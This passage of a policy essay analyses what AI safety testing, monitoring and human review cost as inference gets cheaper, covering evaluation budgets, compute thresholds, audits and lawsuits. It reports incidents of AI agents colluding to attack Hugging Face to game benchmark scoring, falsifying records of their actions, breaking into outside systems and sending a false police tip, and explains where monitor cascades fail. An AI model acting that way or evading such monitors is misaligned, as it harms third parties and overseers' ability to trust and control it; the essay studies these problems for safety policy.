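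A critic could complain that safety's share has halved, even though the company has doubled its safety spending. The last two rows assume that the cost of routine checks falls to a fifth and that the cost of fully testing the newest model triples. These are the smallest changes Gundlach and colleagues found in the price of a fixed benchmark score and in the cost of running the record-holding model, respectively.

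Whether cheaper inference makes a safety budget go further depends on the work. Searching old records for a known kind of problem gets cheaper as the price of a fixed level of capability falls. The cost of finding out what a new model can do depends on the price of frontier models, because the tester has to run the newest model on the hardest tasks.

None of these figures measures how falling inference costs have changed safety spending. Revenue, incidents and political pressure all grew over the same period, so a bigger safety budget wouldn't show that cheaper inference caused the increase. Developers could help answer the question by recording how they use the savings. For example, when OpenAI cut its serving costs by 20% with rewritten code in July, it could have tracked how many of the freed chips went to safety teams.

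### Promises about computing

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling superhuman AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the company never delivered the 20%.

Even if the promise had been kept in full, it would have lost most of its importance, because it was for a share of computing as of a fixed date. For comparison, 20% of Anthropic's 2023 computing budget would be about $87 million, or 0.2% of what the company now spends in a year. A fixed share of each year's computing would keep up with growth, but someone outside the company would still have to check that the safety team received it.

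In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the first version of the share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By this account, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will take further steps to pace AI development only if the whole industry does. A document written to attract investors is weak evidence of what a company spends on safety, but the models of competition between developers would predict Anthropic's refusal to slow down alone.

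Anthropic probably has enough money for its safety work, since Mowshowitz notes that it had $131 billion on hand, but chips may be a tighter limit. The filing says that computing costs significantly more on short-term contracts than on long-term ones, and Anthropic still bought $5 billion of short-term computing in a quarter. While chips are that scarce, a safety team that asks for more of them competes with paying customers.

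### Why a thorough test is expensive when it matters

Testing a model is most useful before release, when its best abilities also cost the most to use. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, explains that reasoning models do better on many tasks the more money someone spends running them, so a cheap test can miss what they are capable of. Cottier suggests that thorough and timely testing could cost millions of dollars a year. But as prices fall, many people can soon afford to use abilities that only an expensive test would have revealed.

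Suppose a new model can carry out a certain attack only if it gets $1,000 worth of inference. A developer that allows $10 per attempt will conclude that the model can't do it. This table shows what the same attack costs later:

| Yearly fall in price | Today | After one year | After two years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-fold | $1,000 | $200 | $40 |
| 13-fold | $1,000 | $77 | $6 |
| 73-fold | $1,000 | $14 | $0.19 |

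The middle row is close to the average rate that Roodman and Bye found. After two years at that rate, anyone could carry out the attack for less than the developer's original $10 limit.

The last row, from Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), is much less certain. It is the median yearly fall in the cost of reaching various scores on an index that combines many tests. A weighted average of the same data gives an implausible 32,000-fold fall, mostly because of one very expensive early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. Without the lowest score level, where o1 has its effect, the weighted average is 27-fold.

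An attack that rarely works is even more expensive to find. If an attack works in 1% of attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. At $1,000 per attempt, that is $300,000. An attacker needs 100 attempts on average, which would cost $100,000 today. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the same attempts would cost $7,700 in a year and about $590 in two years.

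The same arithmetic gives a rough rule for setting a test's budget:

budget per attempt today = what an attacker will be able to spend × (yearly fall in price)^years

To find out what a criminal with $100 could do in two years, a tester would need to spend about $16,900 per attempt today if costs fall 13-fold a year, or $2,500 if they fall fivefold. This assumes that an expensive run on today's model predicts what a cheap run on a later one could do, which seems reasonable for tasks with a clear right answer but is less certain for long agentic work.

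Zhu found that the posted price of any given model hardly changes, so the cheap run will usually be on a later model, which may come from a competitor. A developer that pays for an expensive test is therefore partly paying to warn others about competitors' products, which gives it less reason to buy the test. This is a good argument for governments to pay for some of these tests. Waiting a year would save $923 per attempt, but by then attackers could also pay the lower price.

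### How much a bigger budget reveals

Extra spending raises scores, as it did for DeepSeek v4 Flash in Kassianik and colleagues' hacking challenges, but only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla compared scores with the number of tokens each model used, across many models and benchmarks. As token use increased, the average of the ten best scores rose more and more slowly, then stopped rising. This happened among the models released in each half-year.

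Most of this comparison is between different models, though, and a model may use a lot of tokens because it is struggling. The plateau could therefore come partly from which models use the most tokens. OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b give a cleaner comparison because Ruiloba Portilla could examine each at low, medium and high effort. The larger model scored higher throughout. On a scientific programming test, it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. On an easier test of agents, the smaller model gained more.

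A low spending limit is most misleading for large models on hard tasks, which also matter most for dangerous abilities. Testers can choose a limit by raising it until the score stops improving. If a model solves 40% of tasks at $10, 55% at $100 and 56% at $1,000, the tester can probably stop, but if it solves 70% at $1,000, the score is still rising and the test isn't finished. On most of the benchmarks, models have become able to make good use of more tokens over time, so last year's limit may be too low for this year's models.

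Spending more on testing doesn't help if a model deliberately underperforms, because it can fail a $1,000 test as well as a $10 one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may hide stronger abilities than the company believes, and may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### The bill, the delay and the staff

If each of METR's thousand or so attempts per model cost $1,000, testing a model would cost $1 million, which is what Anthropic spends on computing in about 13 minutes. Five such tests a year would cost about as much as an hour of its computing. A developer of that size can easily afford the kind of testing Cottier describes, even if inference doesn't get any cheaper.

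$1 million is a lot of money for a university or a small non-profit, so cheaper inference could increase outside testing more than developers' own. But outside testers also need access before release, and the developer decides what to charge them.

For the developer, delay probably costs much more than tokens. Anthropic earns about $184 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise that by 10%, and testing holds it back for two weeks. The company would postpone about $260 million in revenue. Making the $1 million test ten times cheaper would save only $900,000, whereas finishing it a week earlier would bring forward about $130 million. (Revenue isn't profit, so the real cost of the delay is smaller.)

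Faster agents could therefore help testing more than cheaper ones, if they shorten the delay. But equipment failures and manual checks take up most of the time METR needs to test a model, and faster agents don't shorten those. A delay also matters more when rivals release models more often. If faster development cuts the gap between releases from six months to two, a two-week testing delay rises from 8% of the gap to about 23%.

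Tests of dangerous abilities also carry risks. Testers normally switch off a model's safeguards to see everything it can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation, but had mistakenly connected them to the real internet. Testers have to pay for secure equipment and for people to set it up correctly, whatever tokens cost.

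Anthropic's search for these incidents shows how cheap inference can help safety work. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three of the four cases, but it missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. After finding the fourth case, it widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs such as web addresses flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then read. They contained no other cases as serious.

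Anthropic doesn't give the cost, so the following is a rough estimate. If transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens, Claude read 92 billion tokens. At November's customer prices for input, that would have cost about $9,000 with a small model and $736,000 with the most expensive one. Reading all 481 million transcripts would have cost 52 times as much, or roughly $480,000 to $38 million. As inference gets cheaper, a developer can afford to have a model read more transcripts and rely less on a crude first scan.

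### Why training-compute thresholds miss some abilities

Some laws base extra scrutiny of a model on how much computation went into training it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The EU's AI Act places additional duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. California's AI safety law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ FLOP along with the company's revenue.

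These rules worked reasonably well while extra training was the main way to get new abilities. Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that inference undermines them because, up to a point, ten times as much inference can improve performance about as much as three to ten times as much training. So a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, well below both thresholds, might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it got 10,000 times its usual inference.

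If an ordinary answer costs 10 cents, one that costs 10,000 times as much would be $1,000. Hardly anyone would pay that for everyday use, but an attacker might need only one such answer. If prices fell 13-fold each year, the same answer would cost about $6 two years later.

Ruiloba Portilla's data allow a rough check of Ord's figure. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25-fold. At those rates, making up a thousandfold gap in training would take between 3,000 and 16,000 times as many tokens, a range that includes Ord's 10,000.

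The plateau is a better reason to doubt the scenario than the exchange rate. If a small model stops improving at a hundred times its usual inference, running it at 10,000 times won't help any further. Ord acknowledges these limits, but points out that developers keep raising them. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model at the time.

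Developers can also use inference during training. They let a model think for a long time to produce good answers, train a new model to give those answers quickly, and repeat the process with the new model. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. After training, it played at a professional level even without searching through possible moves.

This kind of inference counts towards the AI Act's threshold, but Ord notes that the duties apply only once a company puts the model on the European market. A company could use a much stronger model internally for months without telling anyone. Cheaper inference makes the method more affordable. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place, but can't tell from the data whether developers are using it on a large scale.

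Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of spending on research computing at three companies, as they had at OpenAI in 2024. Their share measured in FLOP would be somewhat larger, because chips do less arithmetic per dollar during experiments.

### What could replace the thresholds

The simplest fix is to keep the thresholds and require developers to consider inference when they assess a model's risk. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already does this. This requirement helps with models above the threshold but doesn't cover those below it.

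Ord also discusses a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. A regulator could instead lower the threshold for all models. If inference can improve a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, a regulator worried about models at the level of 10²⁶ FLOP should start checking at 10²⁵. Both options would cover many more harmless models, and the first would also complicate the rules.

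Another proposal is to regulate the company instead of the model. This would make it harder to hide a powerful internal model, because the company's duties would apply whether or not it released the model. It would be less effective against a small firm or a criminal that spends heavily on running someone else's open-weight model.

The most direct alternative is to base the rules on what a model can do with a large inference budget. According to Ord, the AI Act would allow this, but SB 53 wouldn't. However, the law would then depend on tests, and a developer can often get the result it wants by choosing a low spending limit. In the earlier example, the model passes at $10 and fails at $1,000. Such a rule would have to set a minimum budget or require testers to keep spending until the score stops rising.

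Combining the two approaches seems most practical. Training computation is easy to measure before any testing, so a fairly low threshold could determine which models need to be tested. The test results could then determine which precautions the developer has to take. The threshold would still miss the smallest models, but those are the most likely to plateau early.

### Voluntary deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 that contained four safety commitments but no deadlines. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on deadlines with the companies in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, the companies are each to form an internal team that monitors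 model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

Most of these companies probably had people working on safety already, so the first deadline may not add much spending. The deadlines Stan lists don't set a minimum budget or number of staff. A company with 5,000 employees could form a team of three and say it had kept its promise. The commitments are also voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

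An auditor could change incentives if it has enough access and can publish its findings. A company that spends less on safety and testing than its rivals might then lose customers or have trouble raising money. If the auditor reports only to the company that pays it, outsiders will learn little, and careful companies will get no reward.

### Lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a break-in by the company's agents during a test in July. The state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and argues that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

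If courts make developers pay for such damage, harm that was an externality becomes a cost to the company. Suppose better testing would cut the chance of a $1 billion judgment from 10% to 3%, reducing the developer's expected liability by $70 million. If the testing costs $80 million, of which $20 million is inference, the developer won't buy it. If inference gets ten times cheaper, the total falls to $62 million and the testing becomes worthwhile. Without the threat of a judgment, the developer wouldn't have this reason to pay for the testing at either price.

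Liability can also discourage testing. A company that finds a danger and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to test. The strength of this incentive depends on whether courts treat a failure to test as negligence in itself. The case is only a few weeks old, so it's too early to say how much it will change budgets.

### Reviews by outside evaluators

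METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a one-month pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an outside evaluator, examine the risks from agents the companies use internally.

In October, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic hadn't intended, a problem known as misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

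If models' limited abilities are the main protection, each more capable model removes some of it, and the developer has to increase its safety budget to keep the risk from rising. Cheaper inference would help if it improved safeguards faster than it improved the models' abilities, but the review gives little reason to assume that it will.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions during the company's check. Still, an evaluator that needs permission to publish may hesitate to write something that could lead the company to refuse it access next time.

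METR got much more access for two studies it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set for AI that speeds up AI research. In the share filing that Rijo describes, Anthropic says it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. That definition is part of Anthropic's safety policy, so the company has to decide when it has been met, even though meeting it could mean more spending on safety.

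More access also gave METR more information that it couldn't publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and keeping it secret may even slow the race a little. But the secrecy also forces customers, investors and governments to take much of METR's judgement on trust, which makes it harder for them to reward a developer that spends more on safety.

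## What monitoring and human review cost when agents are cheap and fast

A developer does most of its testing before release, but safeguards have to run for as long as anyone uses the model. An automated monitor reads an agent's actions or output and flags or stops anything harmful. The monitor is usually a model too, so its price can fall along with the agent's, and its share of the total cost can stay constant. Human review doesn't get cheaper when inference does.

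### When review costs more than the work

Suppose a task costs $10 to run and a person needs $5 worth of time to review the result. As inference gets cheaper, review takes over the bill:

| Running the task | Human review | Total | Review's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $5 | $15 | 33% |
| $1 | $5 | $6 | 83% |
| $0.10 | $5 | $5.10 | 98% |

Dropping review saves $5 per task in every row. If review removes a 1% chance of a $1,000 mistake, it is worth $10 per task, and the company should keep paying for it whatever tokens cost.

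But the temptation to skip review still grows. A rival that skips it can charge a third less in the first row ($10 instead of $15) and 83% less in the second ($1 instead of $6). The safety tax has risen from 50% of the cost of the unreviewed work to 500%. A company with a fixed budget faces the same pressure. With $15,000 a month, it can run and review 1,000 tasks at the original price. After the first price drop, it can run 2,500 tasks with review or 15,000 without it.

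Cheap inference also makes it worthwhile to run tasks that aren't worth reviewing. A company wouldn't pay $10 to run a task worth $4. At $1 the task becomes worthwhile, but not if checking it costs another $5. Skipping review may be fine if the worst outcome is a badly formatted spreadsheet, but it's a problem if the agent can send emails or fill in forms, because the company's $4 valuation leaves out any harm to the people who receive them.

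As a compromise, a company can have people review a sample of tasks. Checking one task in ten costs an average of 50 cents per task and will soon reveal an agent that makes the same mistake every day. But it will miss nine out of ten individual mistakes, so it protects poorly against an action that does serious damage the first time. A company can do better by having an automated monitor choose which tasks a person reviews.

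### How much computing safeguards use

Anthropic has published some of the most useful figures. Its Constitutional Classifiers are models trained to recognise forbidden requests and answers, using examples generated from a written list of what is allowed. One checks what the user sends and another checks the reply. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that reviews how the leading companies screen their traffic, gives these results for two versions:

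| | First version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | 0.05% |

In Anthropic's tests, the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a forbidden answer) from 86% to 4.4%. That version would add $237 million to a $1 billion inference bill, though *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the extra inference cost as not significant. The later version would add about $10 million.

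Falling token prices can't explain that saving, because if the model and its classifiers both get ten times cheaper, the classifiers still add 23.7% to the cost. Most of the improvement probably came from better design, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The first comes from counting the tokens in 1,000 ordinary Claude.ai exchanges. The second is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, one of Anthropic's larger models, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of running a larger model.

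A monitor that costs 1 cent per task adds 1% to the cost of a $1 task and 50% to the cost of a 2-cent task. Sellers of the cheapest models therefore have the most to gain from leaving the monitor out, and those are the models a fraudster with a million targets would choose.

OpenAI uses a model called Safety Reasoner to work out whether content breaks the rules. This takes a lot of time and computing, so smaller, faster classifiers decide what it assesses, according to *Exstill*. OpenAI also monitors all tool-using work by its Astra model outside the company for signs of misalignment, which it says has a "significant compute cost". Monitoring agents therefore seems expensive enough for even a very large developer to notice.

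As with testing, a monitor that looks for a known kind of harm gets cheaper as the price of a fixed level of capability falls. A monitor that has to understand what the newest agent is doing may need to be almost as capable as that agent, so its cost may follow the price of frontier models.

### Cheap checks followed by expensive ones

Most traffic is harmless, so it would be wasteful to run the best monitor on all of it. Developers instead use a cascade, in which a cheap check looks at everything and passes only the suspicious cases to an expensive one:

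average cost = cheap check + share flagged × expensive check

Suppose a cheap check costs 0.01 cents per exchange, an expensive one costs 1 cent, and the cheap check flags 2% of exchanges for the expensive one. Screening a million exchanges then costs $300, compared with $10,000 if the expensive check ran on all of them.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of filtering in layers to a 2001 system for finding objects in pictures, whose first layer used little computing and rejected the vast majority of candidates. In language models, the first layer can be a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. A probe needs little extra computing because the model has already done most of the work while writing its answer.

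*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a cascade in which a probe scored each exchange first. If the score exceeded a threshold, the system sent the exchange to a small separate classifier and averaged the two scores. On the researchers' own collection of attempted attacks, the cascade was harder to fool than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The probe and the classifier also agreed less often than two classifiers did, so each could catch some attacks the other missed.

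A cascade still misses any harmful exchange that the cheap check doesn't flag, because the expensive check runs only on flagged exchanges. If the cheap check flags 90% of harmful exchanges and the expensive one correctly identifies 95% of those, the cascade catches about 86%. Lowering the cheap check's threshold so that it flags 10% of all exchanges would catch more, but it would raise the cost of screening a million exchanges from $300 to $1,100.

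If cheaper inference cuts the cost of the expensive check to a fifth, the developer can flag 10% of exchanges for the original $300, or keep flagging 2% and save $160. The effect on safety depends on which it chooses, and customers usually can't see the threshold for flagging.

People are often the last layer of a cascade, and false alarms use up their time. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and the automated layers wrongly flag 0.05% of them. Reviewing those 500 false alarms at ten minutes each would take 83 hours, or the full working day of about ten people. If cheaper agents take ten million actions a day, the company needs about a hundred people or a monitor that raises false alarms a tenth as often. A more accurate monitor could save far more money here than a cheaper one.

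### Judging a long task

Agents are harder to monitor than chatbots because each step can look harmless even when the steps together do something the user never authorised. *AgentDoG2* (2026) describes a set of monitors that the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built for this problem. They have between 0.8 billion and 9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the lab has published them for anyone to use.

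The lab also made a benchmark of 1,000 long agent records, which average 57,510 tokens and 49 uses of a tool. Its earlier benchmark averaged 3,950 tokens. At the November customer prices for input, and assuming a reviewer who reads 250 words a minute for $60 an hour, 1,000 judgements would cost roughly:

| Who reads the record | Short records | Long records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A small model at $0.10 per million tokens | $0.40 | $6 |
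| A top model at $8 per million tokens | $32 | $460 |
| A person | $12,000 | $170,000 |

(A real reviewer would skim, which is cheaper but misses more.)

The lab found that its monitors judged agents' behaviour more accurately than much larger closed models did, including GPT-6.1 Sol. If that holds elsewhere, a company wouldn't gain accuracy by paying for the top model. But the lab used the same list of risks for its monitors and its tests, so the monitors may have an advantage on those tests that they would lose on unfamiliar behaviour. The lab also reports an almost hundredfold speedup, but that is relative to its own previous monitors, not to GPT-6.1 Sol.

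The table assumes that the monitor reads each record once, after the agent has finished, which is too late to stop anything. The lab also trained a separate version that judges individual steps, but detecting a problem in the latest step often requires the earlier ones. A monitor that rereads the whole history at each of the 49 steps processes about 1.4 million tokens instead of 57,510, or 25 times as many. A top model would then cost about $11.50 per task, before any discount for repeated text, and a small one about 14 cents. So companies that want to stop harmful actions in time have a strong reason to use small monitors, even if larger ones are somewhat better.

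### Approvals per hour

Many agents can ask the user for permission before they act. Suppose a careful user needs 30 seconds to check each request. Approving all 49 tool calls in an average long task would take about 25 minutes and cost about $25 at the same wage. One person could supervise about two and a half such tasks an hour, however fast the agents were.

Attention is also hard to sustain. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who checks 120 an hour will see a dangerous one about every eight hours. A 99% approval rate could therefore mean that the agent behaves well or that the user has stopped reading. A company could test whether users are still reading by occasionally inserting a request that nobody should approve.

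The alternative is to let the agent act without asking while a monitor checks its actions. Anthropic products such as Claude Code, a coding agent, offer an auto mode in which classifiers block dangerous actions. An imperfect monitor that checks every action is probably safer than a tired person who clicks "yes" to everything, but it's less safe than a careful person who understands the work.

As agents speed up, waiting for human approval takes up a larger share of the total time, just as review takes up a larger share of the total cost when agents get cheaper. If an agent works for ten hours on a job and waits another two for approvals, waiting takes up a sixth of the total time. If the agent does the same work in one hour, waiting takes up two-thirds.

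Automated monitors cause delays too, though much shorter ones. An agent that acts every five seconds and waits one second for each check takes 20% longer. If the agent speeds up to one action per second and the monitor doesn't get faster, the check doubles the time. OpenAI sometimes avoids the delay by running Safety Reasoner in the background while the model continues. But if a background check takes a minute, the slower agent can take 12 more actions before the monitor flags a problem, and the faster one can take 60.

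In its own tests, Anthropic accepted the delay of checking agents' actions before they run. After its agents broke into outside systems, it built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is practical partly because no customer is waiting for the result, so a false alarm only means repeating the test.

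For whole companies, the delay can last weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic reassigned teams and let them return to their usual work only after they met security criteria. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have slowed or paused some training and releases, or given models to selected partners first. Neither has stopped entirely, and both signed a joint letter about pacing frontier development, as one would expect if they fear losing ground by pausing alone.

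### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The most detailed account of what many fast agents can do under weak supervision is about OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, which led to the California lawsuit. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. Many had been stuck on tasks that turned out to be impossible and were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway.

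The agents had a general way to cheat within four hours, as Greenblatt (2026) writes in a shorter post with the same title. But they didn't begin attacking Hugging Face until July 11, more than two days after the message board opened. A person who read the board once a day would have been too late to prevent the cheating but could have stopped the agents before the attack. So the agents' speed doesn't seem to have been the main problem, at least for the attack. Intervening would have been harder once the attack started, since more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in.

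The investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it can't show why the agents could continue until Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. Close supervision seems unlikely, because OpenAI has said that agents had used such message boards during training since May and that they compromised more of its own systems after July 13.

To review the incident, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of inference, which OpenAI provided for free. That is roughly $300 for each of about 1,300 transcripts, although some of the inference was used for other experiments. If prices fall five- to thirteenfold in a year, the same analysis would cost between about $31,000 and $80,000, but the investigators would still need time to interpret the results.

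They would also still have to decide how far to trust their tools. Wijk and colleagues had too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". Their automated search found 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had successfully falsified part of the record of its actions. The cases they saw were small tests, but the search missed at least one falsification they knew about, and more careful ones would be harder to spot. A cheap monitor that relies on the agent's record may therefore give false reassurance, and keeping a separate record that the agent can't change adds to the cost of supervision.

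### What Anthropic's monitors would have caught

The incidents at Anthropic involved single agents, each of which worked for between about 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have stopped the three it had studied in depth:

| Monitor | Result |
| --- | --- |
| New live monitors that block actions | Catch this behaviour reliably |
| The cyber classifiers sold with Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
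| Auto-mode classifiers | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the agent's reasoning afterwards | Would have missed the most worrying case |

The missed case was a test in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. Cheaper tokens wouldn't fix this, because the same monitor would probably make the same mistake on every run. A monitor that saw only the model's actions might have done better.

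The live monitors may do worse on new kinds of behaviour than their results in the table, because Anthropic built them after the incidents and then tested them on the same kind of behaviour. But the Fable 5 classifiers already existed as a commercial safeguard, so for these incidents at least, Anthropic had an affordable monitor available. It had left such safeguards off during the tests where the incidents happened because it believed that the agents had no internet access.

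Britain's AI safety institute had a similar problem with the same model when it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

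Less dramatic incidents may be better evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, or got around limits on what they could access. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had minimal real-world effects.

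In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

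Cheap inference makes tasks like this common. Each attempt is worth very little, so nobody would pay a person to watch it. The possible harm falls on a stranger, and in this case the only safeguard that worked belonged to the police. Anthropic has some reason to care, because it had to brief the White House and notify every agency involved. A small company running the same agents might never find out what they had done.

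*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This makes economic sense when agents are cheap, because monitoring costs money for every action, while blocking a connection costs about the same for ten agents as for ten thousand. But Anthropic gives up testing how its models behave on the real web, and a customer who wants an agent to book flights can't block web access.

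Making agents better behaved also reduces the need for supervision. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. That's a big improvement, but 30% is still too high to run the agents safely without a monitor. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may not predict their behavior on the real internet.

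### Why groups of agents need different supervision

Cheap inference encourages companies to use teams of agents. Having the agents supervise each other would be convenient, but it may not work. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had plenty of chances to do so. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined in because they thought the research into cheating would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. They had conventions for telling each other to stop, but used them mainly to avoid interfering with each other's work.

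A company could assign one agent only to supervise the others. Adding this supervisor to a team of nine agents would raise the inference bill by roughly 11% if it used as many tokens as each of them. Nobody had given the Hugging Face agents that job, so their behaviour doesn't show whether such a supervisor would object or join in.

Another cheap measure is to watch the agents that direct the others. One agent on the message board sent an estimated 10% of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. If a company can afford to watch 50 of its 1,000 agents closely, picking them at random has a 5% chance of including a particular coordinator, but picking the 50 that send the most instructions would probably include it. Stopping the agent that sent 10% of the assignments might not have been enough, though, because other coordinators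 became more active as the attack developed.

Bad behaviour can also spread. Agents used the board to share ways to cheat, and the technique for falsifying records spread after its inventors posted it there. Some agents also persuaded others with little budget left to risk failing their own tasks by joining experiments meant to benefit the group.

When agents copy each other's cheating, a sample of human reviews achieves less. If agents cheat independently, checking 5% of them gives a fair estimate of how many cheat, and missing one cheater means missing one bad result. But if ten teammates see a successful cheat and half of them copy it, missing the first cheater leads to five more. Catching the first case early is worth much more than catching a later one, so a company should spend more of its monitoring budget at the start of a run and on agents whose work many others can see.

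A monitor that only marks cheating as failed work could lead the rest of the team to try a better-hidden cheat. The Hugging Face agents expected the scoring system to reject their first way of cheating, so they looked for ways to hide it. It would probably be safer to stop the cheating agent and remove its messages before others read them, which requires a monitor that works as fast as the agents. A person who reads the results the next morning can throw away the bad work, but by then the agents may have been copying each other all night.

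## Whether safety research keeps pace when agents do the research

Developers also use agents for AI research. Some of this research makes models more capable and some makes them safer, and agents may not speed up both equally.

Agents help most with small, quick experiments. Suppose an experiment takes a week to program and two weeks to run on a large group of chips. If an agent writes the program in an hour, the experiment takes about two weeks instead of three, so the work goes only about 1.5 times as fast. If the run takes half an hour, the same agent cuts the total from 40.5 working hours to 1.5, which is 27 times as fast. Someone also has to decide which experiments get time on the chips.

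### The speed-up at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement is METR's assessment of Anthropic, described in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

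The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version has several plausible interpretations.

As recently as the spring, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but probably hadn't sped up progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, but attributed this to reasoning models. So some of the faster progress came from a new kind of model, regardless of whether people or AI agents did the research.

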